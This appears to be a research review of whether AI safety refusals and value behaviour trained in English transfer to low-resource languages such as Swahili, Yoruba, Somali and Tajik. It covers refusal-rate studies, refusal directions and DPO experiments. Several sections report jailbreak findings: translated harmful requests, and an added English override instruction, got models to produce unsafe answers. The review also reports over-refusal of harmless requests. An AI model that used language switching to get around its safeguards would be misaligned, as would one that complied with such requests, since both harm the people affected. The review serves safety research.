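# Transfer of AI safety and value behaviour into low-resource languages

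## Safety training, low-resource languages and what it means for behaviour to transfer

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a large body of text and uses them to write new text. Before releasing a model, developers train it on examples that teach it to refuse requests for help with fraud, violence and other harm, and on others that shape the moral advice it gives. Most published examples of this kind are in English, but people write to the models in many languages. Developers therefore depend on *cross-lingual transfer*, in which behaviour trained in one language appears in another without training in that language. They depend on it most for *low-resource languages*, which have little digital text or language technology, however many people speak them.

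### How a model learns to refuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text, and when it errs, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. After weeks or months, this produces a base model, which writes fluently but does not reliably refuse harmful requests and is about as likely to continue a scam letter as a recipe.

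Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023) outlines how this worked for ChatGPT. OpenAI first trained the model on good answers that people wrote to sample prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. People also ranked answers the model generated. OpenAI used these rankings to train a separate reward model, which scores answers, and then used the scores to make the assistant more likely to give answers that people prefer. *Preference training* is the general name for training a model to favour responses that people, or another model, rated as better.

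In safety training, the examples pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with real answers. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as safe only if it avoids harmful content and stays useful. A model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests but be useless, so some studies subtract the refusal rate on harmless requests from the rate on harmful ones and call the difference refusal selectivity.

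Safety training changes a model's weights in response to particular examples, without anyone having to write a rule such as "refuse fraud in every language". Refusals in a language absent from those examples depend on how well the change transfers. Some transfer is likely because the same weights handle every language, but the model has had far less training in Yoruba than in English.

### Why the examples are mostly English

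English dominates the text available for training. W3Techs (2026) put English at 49.7% of all websites whose language it knew on 30 June 2026, compared with 6.1% for Spanish and 6.0% for German. Post-training also needs people to write refusals and compare answers. Lemofouet and colleagues note that most safety methods rely on large annotated datasets, which do not exist for most of the world's languages. Researchers therefore reuse existing datasets. Even *MPO* (2025), a paper on safety training across languages, evaluates its models with PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of English preference pairs.

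*SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open safety datasets, named the lack of non-English data as the most apparent gap in the field. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, cite a catalogue in which 78.5% of the datasets are only in English. They also report that developers train guard models, the separate classifiers that screen requests or answers for harm, mostly on English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 300 publications for *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* and found that even non-English languages with plenty of text get little attention in research.

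These counts cover published work. Companies disclose little about their training data, so outsiders partly have to guess the mix of languages used to train a commercial model. When such a model refuses a harmful request in Swahili, they often cannot tell whether the refusal transferred from English or the company trained the model on Swahili examples.

### Measuring how much a language has

Studies in this field mostly classify languages as high- or low-resource by one of two measures. The simpler one is a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages that supplied most of GPT-3's pre-training text. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, call a language high-resource above 1%, medium-resource from 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Lai and colleagues had earlier used the same cut-offs,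 with an extra band below 0.01%. Aziz and colleagues use this share as a stand-in for the mix of data a given model was trained on, because developers seldom publish it.

In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sort languages into classes from 0 to 5 by how much unlabelled text they have (Wikipedia pages) and how many labelled datasets (entries in two large catalogues). Labelled text is text that people have marked up for some task. Class 5 has seven languages, including English. Class 0 has 2,191 languages, or 88% of the total, with about a billion speakers and virtually no text that a model could train on.

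The table shows the measures side by side. The speaker numbers, which include second-language speakers, and the Common Crawl shares come from Lai and colleagues. The classes come from Joshi and colleagues.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,452 | 45.9% | 5 |
| German | 134 | 5.9% | 5 |
| Dutch | 30 | 2.1% | 4 |
| Korean | 81 | 0.65% | 4 |
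| Indonesian | 199 | 0.80% | 3 |
| Bengali | 272 | 0.093% | 3 |
| Swahili | 71 | 0.0077% | 2 |

Speaker numbers predict very little about how much text a language has. Bengali has nine times as many speakers as Dutch but less than a twentieth of the text. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) lists Yoruba in class 2 with 47 million native speakers, Belarusian in class 3 with 5.1 million, and Tajik in class 1 with 8.4 million.

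The yardsticks also classify some languages differently. Bengali is low-resource by web share, but it is in class 3 with Indonesian, which has over eight times the share. Swahili falls far below the 0.1% line, but Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, treat it as a middle case because developers can find more curated datasets for it than for Hausa. Neither choice is wrong, since web share is closer to what pre-training uses and labelled data is closer to what post-training uses. But two papers on "low-resource languages" may have tested quite different sets of languages, so their averages are not directly comparable.

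### Safety behaviour and value behaviour

Onuoha and colleagues found at least three meanings of "AI safety" in their sources: detecting hateful or other harmful content, testing whether users can get a model to produce content it was trained to refuse, and testing whether a model with access to tools commits fraud or leaks private data. Here, *safety behaviour* means only refusing or safely handling harmful requests while answering harmless ones.

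*Value behaviour* covers the moral judgements, priorities and advice that a model gives when it has no reason to refuse. For example, a user might ask whether to report a cousin who cheats on his taxes, or whether an eldest daughter may move abroad while her parents are ill. The model should answer such questions, and its answers will favour some considerations over others.

A researcher can score safety behaviour by counting refusals, given an agreed list of harmful requests. Value behaviour has no comparable standard, so a model whose advice differs between English and Hausa may have failed or may have adapted sensibly. The distinction is not absolute, because what merits a refusal can also vary with culture and law, as Ivanova notes. Even so, good results on one kind of behaviour are weak evidence of good results on the other. For example, a model could refuse every fraud request in Hausa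 but still give Hausa speakers advice suited to a household in Ohio.

### Too little text, and words that do not match

Transfer faces two obstacles, which writers on the subject often conflate. The first is scarcity, where the model has seen so little of a language that it handles everything in it badly, including moral questions. The second is a mismatch in moral vocabulary, the words a language uses to evaluate conduct and character. For example, a dictionary may translate a word as "immoral" even though its speakers apply it to a different range of acts than English speakers apply "immoral" to.

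Vocabulary can be a problem even when a language has plenty of text, as Mandarin shows. Chinese makes up 4.9% of Common Crawl in Lai and colleagues' figures, well inside the high-resource band, yet the usual Mandarin translation of "immoral" does not cover the same acts as the English word. More Mandarin text will help a model learn how Mandarin speakers use their word, but the word will still differ in meaning from the English one.

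*Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) makes a related argument about Mandarin in Taiwan. Its core hypothesis is that a guard model needs cultural knowledge from pre-training, and that fine-tuning it on translated safety data is not enough. This hypothesis concerns local knowledge in general more than moral words. Common Crawl figures treat Chinese as one language, and text from Taiwan is only part of it, so Taiwanese text may be scarce even though Chinese is classed as high-resource.

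Comparing Tajik with Farsi, the Persian of Iran, comes close to isolating the opposite case. Ivanova describes the two as largely mutually intelligible, though Tajik uses the Cyrillic script. They presumably share most of their moral vocabulary, but Persian makes up 0.66% of Common Crawl, while Tajik is in class 1. If a model judged the same dilemma differently in the two, script and quantity of text would be the likely explanations.

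Text scarcity and mismatched vocabulary also need different remedies. Scarcity calls for more text or for methods that need less of it. When vocabulary doesn't match, someone has to find out what speakers mean by their words and then decide how the model should handle the mismatch.

### One request in three versions

A user might ask in English for a text message that appears to come from his grandmother's bank, so that she will reply with her PIN. A well-trained assistant would decline.

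A *literal prompt* is a close translation of such a request. In Swahili it would keep the grandmother, the bank and the PIN, probably in somewhat bookish grammar. A *localised prompt* is one that native speakers have rewritten to fit local idiom and circumstances. A writer in Nairobi might replace the bank with a mobile-money service and mix some English into the Swahili, since Lemofouet and colleagues point out that switching between languages is a common way to communicate in African settings.

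The literal prompt keeps the content the same, so a difference from the English result probably comes from the language, but the prompt may be a sentence that no Swahili speaker would send. The localised prompt is closer to real use but changes the content, so a drop in refusals could come from the new scenario as easily as from the language. Krasnodębska and colleagues report that test-makers use the full range of methods between these two, from unchecked machine translation to prompts that people write from scratch. Onuoha and colleagues traced some content labelled "native-authored" back to machine-translated English, so test-makers' labels need care.

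When the Swahili request arrives, transfer can fail at four points:

1. Comprehension. The model misreads the request, perhaps as a question about a genuine bank notice, or replies with something irrelevant.
2. Recognition of harm. It follows the words but does not register the deception. The mobile-money version carries more risk here if the training text rarely mentions that kind of fraud.
3. Refusal. It registers the harm and writes the message anyway.
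4. Moral judgement. It refuses, but the reasons it gives fit badly. It might cite banking rules to a user whose family would speak first of the respect owed to an elder. The same weakness can show up with no refusal in play, for instance if he asks whether he may borrow her money without telling her and pay it back on Friday.

Aziz and colleagues stress that one cannot tell from the replies alone whether a model failed to recognise a request as harmful or recognised it and failed to refuse, because it writes the scam message in both cases. Comprehension failures also distort the compliance rate, which Ivanova defines as the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse. Under that definition, an irrelevant reply in broken Tajik counts as compliance, even though it would not help anyone commit a crime.

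### Activations, layers and directions

To separate these cases, researchers look at what happens inside the model between request and reply. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers, called *activations*, transforms it and passes it on. Activations change with every request, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, deeper layers combine simple features into more abstract ones, so an image model's early layers may detect edges and its later layers faces. If the English and Swahili versions of the grandmother request produce similar activations at some layer, whatever the model learned to do with the English version could carry over to the Swahili one.

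An activation with thousands of numbers is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a *direction* is a line of travel through that space. To find the *harmfulness direction*, Aziz and colleagues record activations at one layer for a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average each set, subtract the harmless average from the harmful one, and scale the result to length one:

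$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_N}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_N \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = h(x) \cdot v$$

Here $\mu_H$ and $\mu_N$ are the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, $h(x)$ is the activation for a request $x$, and $s(x)$ is its *harmfulness score*, which measures how far the request lies along the direction. For example, in two dimensions, if the harmful average is (4, 5) and the harmless average is (1, 1), their difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). The harmful average then scores 6.4 and the harmless average scores 1.4. A new request with activation (3, 4) scores 5.0, much closer to the harmful average's score.

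Researchers use the direction in two ways. They can read the score to see whether the activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. They can also add the direction to the activations, or remove it, while the model is writing, to see whether refusals become more or less common. Ivanova and others call it the refusal direction because of this second use.

The subtraction captures any average difference between the two sets of requests, which may include more than harm. Ivanova's harmful prompts come from three safety-testing collections and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions, so the sets may also differ in topic and phrasing. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has recognised harm. The evidence is stronger when adding or removing the direction also changes whether the model refuses.

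## How often models refuse harmful requests in different languages

The simplest test of transfer is to send a model the same harmful requests in several languages and count how often it refuses. Researchers have run this test since 2023 and have mostly found fewer refusals in low-resource languages. The size of the gap depends heavily on the model, which low-resource languages they test, and how they count nonsensical replies.

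### The first results, on GPT-4 and ChatGPT

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) machine-translated 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used English test set, into twelve languages and sent them to GPT-4. They translated the replies back into English and labelled each by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. GPT-4 answered fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. In the other eight languages, it answered between 0.6% (Italian) and 13% (Bengali).

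The paper's headline figure, 79%, is higher because it is the share of requests that GPT-4 answered in at least one of the four low-resource languages. Someone who tried only one of these languages, rather than all four, would have got an answer 35% of the time on average.

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two situations. In the unintentional one, a person writes a harmful request in their own language. In the intentional one, the person also adds an English instruction meant to defeat the model's safety training. Native speakers translated 315 English requests into nine languages. GPT-4 graded the replies, after the researchers had checked its grading against human labels.

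In the unintentional situation, both ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to fewer than 1% of English requests. ChatGPT's unsafe rate was 4.3% in high-resource languages and 14.9% in low-resource ones. For GPT-4, the rates were 3.6% and 10.2%. The added instruction raised the average unsafe rate outside English to 80.9% for ChatGPT and 40.7% for GPT-4, and the English rates to 72.1% and 28.3%. With the instruction, the amount of text available in a language made little difference. Deng and colleagues suspect that the instruction largely determined the reply, whatever the language of the request.

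GPT-4 looks much safer in low-resource languages in this study (10%) than in the one by Yong and colleagues (35%), although both used the same version. The choice of languages probably explains much of the difference. Bengali is in both studies and has similar rates, 12.7% and 13.3%, though this could be luck because the requests differed. GPT-4's results also ranged from 16% to 53% across just four low-resource languages, so any average depends a lot on which languages are included.

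### Open models in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues ran a much broader test in 2026 on three small models with publicly available weights: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They used 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages, machine-translated from English. Another model judged whether each reply was a refusal.

On average, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource languages. Most of the drop is therefore between medium-resource languages and low-resource ones, which each make up less than 0.1% of web text. The table gives each model's refusal rate.

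| Language | Qwen, harmful | Qwen, harmless | Gemma, harmful | Gemma, harmless | Llama, harmful | Llama, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5 | 0.4 | 97.9 | 2.0 | 92.7 | 0.4 |
| High-resource average | 85.6 | 0.9 | 94.5 | 1.7 | 83.5 | 0.6 |
| Medium-resource average | 74.4 | 2.5 | 92.5 | 1.6 | 69.8 | 1.1 |
| Low-resource average | 28.8 | 13.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Swahili | 22.9 | 9.0 | 86.2 | 1.0 | 38.6 | 0.8 |
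| Amharic | 4.4 | 5.4 | 72.7 | 14.4 | 9.8 | 7.0 |
| Burmese | 29.5 | 8.4 | 54.9 | 3.8 | 40.2 | 8.0 |
| Khmer | 31.1 | 7.0 | 74.3 | 5.4 | 44.8 | 5.2 |
| Sinhala | 41.4 | 11.6 | 67.0 | 5.8 | 40.9 | 4.8 |
| Yoruba | 43.5 | 39.8 | 66.6 | 30.4 | 20.8 | 9.8 |

Refusal rates depend about as much on the model as on the language. Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili, almost as many as in Japanese (89.7%), while Qwen refused only 22.9% in Swahili. A small model can therefore refuse most harmful requests even in a low-resource language. Refusal rates also don't always rise with the amount of text available in a language. Llama refused 75.2% in Greek but only 57.0% in Japanese, which has a larger share of the web.

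Ivanova tested a larger Qwen model, with 14 billion weights, in several languages, including some that Aziz and colleagues left out. It complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and 92.0% in Tajik. The model may handle Belarusian better because it is closely related to Russian. The smaller Qwen failed to refuse 56.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, so doubling the model's size brought no visible improvement there, although the two studies used different judges.

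The smaller Qwen model refused 67.0% of harmful requests in Persian, while the larger one refused only 8.0% in Tajik. Because Persian and Tajik are so similar, Tajik's script and shortage of text are much more likely to have caused this gap than differences in moral vocabulary.

### Refusals of harmless requests

If a model cannot follow Yoruba and often replies with an apology, it will refuse many harmful requests and many harmless ones too. Refusal selectivity (the harmful rate minus the harmless one) corrects for this. Averaged over the three models in the study by Aziz and colleagues, it comes to:

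$$\text{high-resource: } 87.9 - 1.1 = 86.8 \qquad \text{low-resource: } 43.9 - 9.8 = 34.1$$

The refusal rate for harmful requests fell by half between the two groups, but selectivity fell by about three-fifths. Selectivity in low-resource languages was 60.2 points for Gemma, 26.6 for Llama and 15.3 for Qwen.

Qwen's results in Yoruba show why it matters to correct for refusals of harmless requests. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, its highest rate among the six low-resource languages, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones, so its selectivity was only 3.7 points. In Amharic, selectivity was slightly negative, because Qwen refused 5.4% of harmless requests and 4.4% of harmful ones.

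Models refuse harmless requests unusually often in Yoruba. Without Yoruba, the average refusal rate for harmless requests in low-resource languages drops to 6.5%, while the rate for harmful requests stays at 43.9%. In the other five languages, the main failure is that models do not refuse harmful requests.

### Harmful answers and garbled ones

Counting garbled and irrelevant replies as compliance can greatly inflate a compliance rate. In the study by Yong and colleagues, GPT-4 refused only 4.6% of the harmful requests in Hmong, so counting all other replies as compliance would give a rate of 95%. But only 29% of the replies were on-topic answers, and 67% were unclear. In the unclear replies, GPT-4 often just identified the language or translated the request into English. In others, it repeated phrases or misread a key word.

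Ivanova's compliance rates include such replies, so the rate of harmful answers in Tajik is at most 92.0% and could be much lower. For Belarusian, she reports both a compliance rate of about 24% and an attack success rate of 16%, which presumably counts only harmful answers.

The clearest evidence on garbled replies comes from Somali. In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) sent 100 harmful requests in English and Somali to four small open models, with an English instruction to be "helpful, harmless, and honest". One of the models was Aya-23-8B, which Cohere trained for 23 languages, but not Somali. A Claude model sorted most replies into three groups, and Dahir, a native speaker, labelled the rest and checked a sample. None of the English replies was unclear.

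| Model | English: refused | English: answered | Somali: refused | Somali: answered | Somali: unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 17 | 5 | 4 | 91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 81 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 4 | 25 | 4 | 71 |

Llama's refusals fell by 93 points between English and Somali, but its harmful answers rose by only 12. Aya refused far less often in Somali than in English, but it also gave fewer harmful answers. Judging by refusals alone would therefore greatly overestimate how much usable help these models gave.

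Dahir also sent the models 50 harmless Somali requests to test how well they could use the language. Gemma gave a helpful reply to 32% of them, and the other three models managed 2% or less. Aya refused 34% of them. A model that can't answer an ordinary question in Somali is unlikely to be much help with a harmful one. The control set was small, and one person wrote the translations and checked the labels. Dahir ran three of the models in a compressed form, which may have hurt their Somali more than their English. These limitations alone are unlikely to explain differences this large.

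The garbled replies should not be counted as safe, though. Some of the requests concerned self-harm, and a nonsensical reply doesn't help a person in distress. Any protection that garbling provides may also disappear as models improve. Of the 30 Somali replies that engaged with a harmful request, Dahir found that nine were coherent passages mostly in Somali. All nine came from Gemma, the model that was best at Somali and also refused the most. As models get better at Somali, garbled replies therefore seem to give way to a mixture of refusals and usable harmful answers, in proportions that depend on how well the safety training transfers.

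### Tests in West African and South Asian languages

Two other studies from 2026 include commercial models. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in English and four Nigerian languages. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. Igala has about two million speakers and is almost absent from language datasets.

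These numbers are weak evidence about the size of the gap. With 14 requests per language, a single reply changes a refusal rate by seven percentage points. The English requests were blunt, while those in the other languages asked for similar things within a culturally familiar story or role. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of language from that of framing, though Faruna argues that language was the dominant factor. The software also detected refusals mainly by searching for English phrases, so it could have counted a polite refusal in Hausa as compliance.

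The paper's summary measure has a further problem. Faruna defines it as the fraction of English refusals lost in the other language:

$$\mathrm{RCD}(L) = 1 - \frac{R_L}{R_{EN}}$$

$R_L$ is the refusal rate in language $L$, and $R_{EN}$ is the rate in English. For Igala, the formula gives 1 − 35/90, or about 0.61, but the published value is 0.55, which is the difference between 90% and 35%. The refusal rates themselves are safer to use than the published value.

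Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, ran a far larger test. They wrote 500 English prompts about topics such as caste, religion, health and politics, and native speakers translated them into twelve South Asian languages. A quarter of the prompts were harmless controls. Ten models produced 60,000 replies, which GPT-4o labelled as safe (50.5%), unsafe (18.7%), refusals (18.4%) or ambiguous (12.4%). The refusal figure doesn't show how often models refused harmful prompts, because it includes refusals of harmless prompts and the labelling guidelines allow an appropriate refusal to count as safe.

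Grok-3 gave unsafe replies 1.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 2.6%, compared with 20.7% for GPT-4o Mini and nearly half for two older, smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-7B. Mistral was also unhelpful, refusing 61.6% of the harmless prompts in Punjabi. The models gave more refusals and ambiguous replies in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi than in Hindi or Marathi. In Odia, 53.8% of Qwen's replies were ambiguous. As in Somali, some of the models' weakness in languages with less text shows up as replies that are hard to classify.

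The study reports that a model's replies to all twelve translations of a prompt received the same label only 12.8% of the time. Another of its measures gives much higher consistency across languages, from 58% to 85% for individual models. The lower figure requires all twelve labels to match, while the higher ones presumably count partial agreement. Labelling errors also lower exact agreement. If GPT-4o mislabelled one reply in ten at random, all twelve labels would be right for only about 28% of prompts, even if the model behaved identically in every language. The 12.8% figure therefore exaggerates how often a change of language changes a model's behaviour.

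### Larger and newer models

The sharpest drops in refusals were in open models with 14 billion weights or fewer, most of them released in 2024. Results for newer models are more mixed. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) covers ten models that could call an outside tool before replying, in seven languages including Igbo, Swahili and Lao. When the models replied to harmful requests without calling the tool, 2.0% of their replies were harmful. But for Gemma-4-31B, a much larger successor to the Gemma model in the earlier tests, the rate ranged from 1.7% in the lowest language to 24.5% in Igbo.

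Qwen-3.5-27B gave no harmful replies of this kind in any of the seven languages. All the harm the researchers observed from it came after it called the tool. Testing only direct replies, as most of the studies here do, would have given this model a perfect score.

Commercial models now seldom refuse harmless requests, at least in medicine. *HealMed* (2026) reports how often four of them refused open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, refused 1.5% of the questions in Swahili and 2.0% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. These rates are far below the 9.8% average for small models in low-resource languages, although the questions were different. They don't show how often the same models would refuse a harmful request in Zulu.

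Developers report their own safety tests in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and rarely refused benign ones. An overall result like this does not show the rate for an individual language such as Igbo.

Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, responded harmlessly to 97.84% of harmful requests and refused 0.06% of benign ones, according to *Section 8*, an online summary of part of the model's card. The summary reports minimal differences across Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, all of which are high- or medium-resource languages by web share. Even Gemma-2-9B, a small model from 2024, refused between 88.3% and 97.9% of harmful requests in these seven languages when Aziz and colleagues tested it, but it refused only 54.9% in Burmese. Similar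 results across the seven languages therefore can't establish that the gap has closed in low-resource ones. That would take a current frontier model's refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests in languages such as Burmese, Igbo and Tajik, and none of these sources gives them.

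## What safety training in one language does in another

Developers teach refusals mainly through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Even with only English examples, this training can change how a model behaves in Korean or Latvian. The effect is usually weaker in languages with less text available.

### What the training changes

Supervised fine-tuning makes a good answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ more likely by reducing the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to $y$. For a request to write a scam message, $y$ would be a refusal, and the method would not also show the model an answer to avoid.

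Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. Three of the studies below use a form of it that *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, usually shortened to DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Its loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

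- $D$ is the training set, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over its examples.
- $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from before training.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model close to the frozen copy.

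*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives this loss from the older method with a reward model. If a reward $r(x,y)$ scores each answer, the model that best balances a high reward against staying close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the rejected answer's reward from the preferred one's cancels that term and leaves the expression inside $\sigma$.

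Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of a refusal and halves the probability of the scam message, the loss falls to about 0.63.

### Why English training can reach other languages

Neither loss has a term for language, so a change in the shared weights should affect an English request and its Spanish translation in similar ways, as long as their activations are similar.

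Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, examined this inside mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion weights. They looked at the part of each layer that consists of thousands of small units, or neurons. Its output is a sum over them:

$$\text{output}(h) = \sum_j g(k_j \cdot h)\, v_j$$

Here $h$ is the incoming activation, $k_j$ is the pattern that neuron $j$ responds to, and $v_j$ is what it adds to the activation when it fires. The function $g$ passes on large positive values and keeps negative ones near zero. Two sentences with similar $h$ therefore fire the same neurons, whatever their language.

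The researchers used English prompts to find 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that contributed to toxic text. Some of these neurons made sexual or abusive words more likely in several languages at once. Turning all 36 down cut the average toxicity score across 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO on English examples also reduced the activity of these neurons in the other languages.

### Early results in favour of transfer

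The researchers in this study used DPO to train models on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. Before training, mGPT produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 46.8% of test prompts, averaged over the 17 languages. After training, it did so for 3.9%. The rate for Llama 3, which has 8 billion weights, fell from 64.2% to 20.1%, perhaps less sharply because the researchers trained under 2% of its weights.

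This is strong evidence that English training can change behaviour in other languages, but it covers a narrow task and no low-resource languages. Li and colleagues could test only high- and medium-resource languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Arabic, Korean, Russian and Indonesian, because their toxicity classifier supported no others. The task, continuing a text without abuse, is also easier to learn from word choice than refusing a politely worded request for help with fraud. Li and colleagues note that earlier studies had found little transfer for refusals.

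In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) tested general answer quality instead. They started with Aya 23 8B, which had had no preference training, and trained versions of it on 50,000 prompts in English, in five languages, or in all 23 languages it supports. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each version's answers with the original model's, with ties allowed.

One study compared DPO with online training, in which the model writes new answers during training and a reward model scores them. After online training in English only, the new model won 46.3% of comparisons in the other 22 languages and lost 39.3%. This 7-point lead was close to its 9-point lead in English (47.5% to 38.5%). Training on English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese raised the result in the remaining 18 languages to 54.9% wins and 35.5% losses. DPO's gains in languages outside the training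 data were only 2 to 4 points.

The 23 languages include Hindi and Persian but none with as little text available as Swahili or Yoruba. The reward model that scored the answers also worked about as well in other languages as in English, and its choices matched GPT-4 Turbo's 87.3% of the time on average. Preference training in a language depends on having a reward model that works well in that language.

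### Training directly in low-resource languages

Adding safety examples in a language should fix the problem if a shortage of them is the only cause. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2 7B. They machine-translated English preference data into other languages and trained the model on all of them together. The high-resource languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the low-resource ones were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba (spoken in Kenya), Halh Mongolian and Urdu.

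The table gives two measures of replies to harmful requests. The relevant rate is the share of all replies that made sense and responded to the request, including refusals. The harmful rate is the share of relevant replies that were harmful.

| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Relevant, high-resource | Relevant, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
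| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Training with a reward model | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate of harmful responses by 20 percentage points in high-resource languages but only 10 in low-resource ones, although each language had the same amount of training data. Fine-tuning on a single low-resource language did not help in low-resource languages. Since the starting model was about equally harmful in both groups, the gap appeared during safety training.

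The low-resource figures are based on few replies, because the harmful rate excludes irrelevant replies, which made up more than 70% of the total. Multiplying the average harmful rate by the average share of relevant replies gives a rough estimate of the share of all replies that were harmful. In low-resource languages, this was about 20% both before and after fine-tuning, while refusals rose from about 5% to 8% of all replies.

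The reward model's failure is easier to interpret because it picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is no better than chance. Training the model against those scores could hardly have taught it to refuse in Hausa.

Shen and colleagues attribute the gap between high- and low-resource languages to the shortage of text in pre-training. To test this, they repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pre-training. The harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both groups of languages, so the extra text may have helped a little, but it didn't narrow the gap.

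### English-only training in European languages

A larger and more recent experiment shows substantial but incomplete transfer. For *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) built RefusEU, a set of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. They used DPO to train refusals back into versions of Llama 3.1 from which others had removed them. They then used classifiers to count harmful answers to 1,400 test requests per language.

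The study classes Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource, though all have far more text available than Swahili. The high-resource group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The table shows the average share of harmful answers in each group.

| Training data | 8B, high-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
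|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All languages except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Safety training in English alone removed nearly nine-tenths of the 70B model's harmful answers in the lower-resource languages. The remaining rate was still over ten times the rate after training in all 12 languages, and it reached 19.8% in Slovenian. The comparison slightly overstates the value of covering more languages, because the English-only set had 2,889 examples and the full set had 34,668. More English examples might have closed part of the gap.

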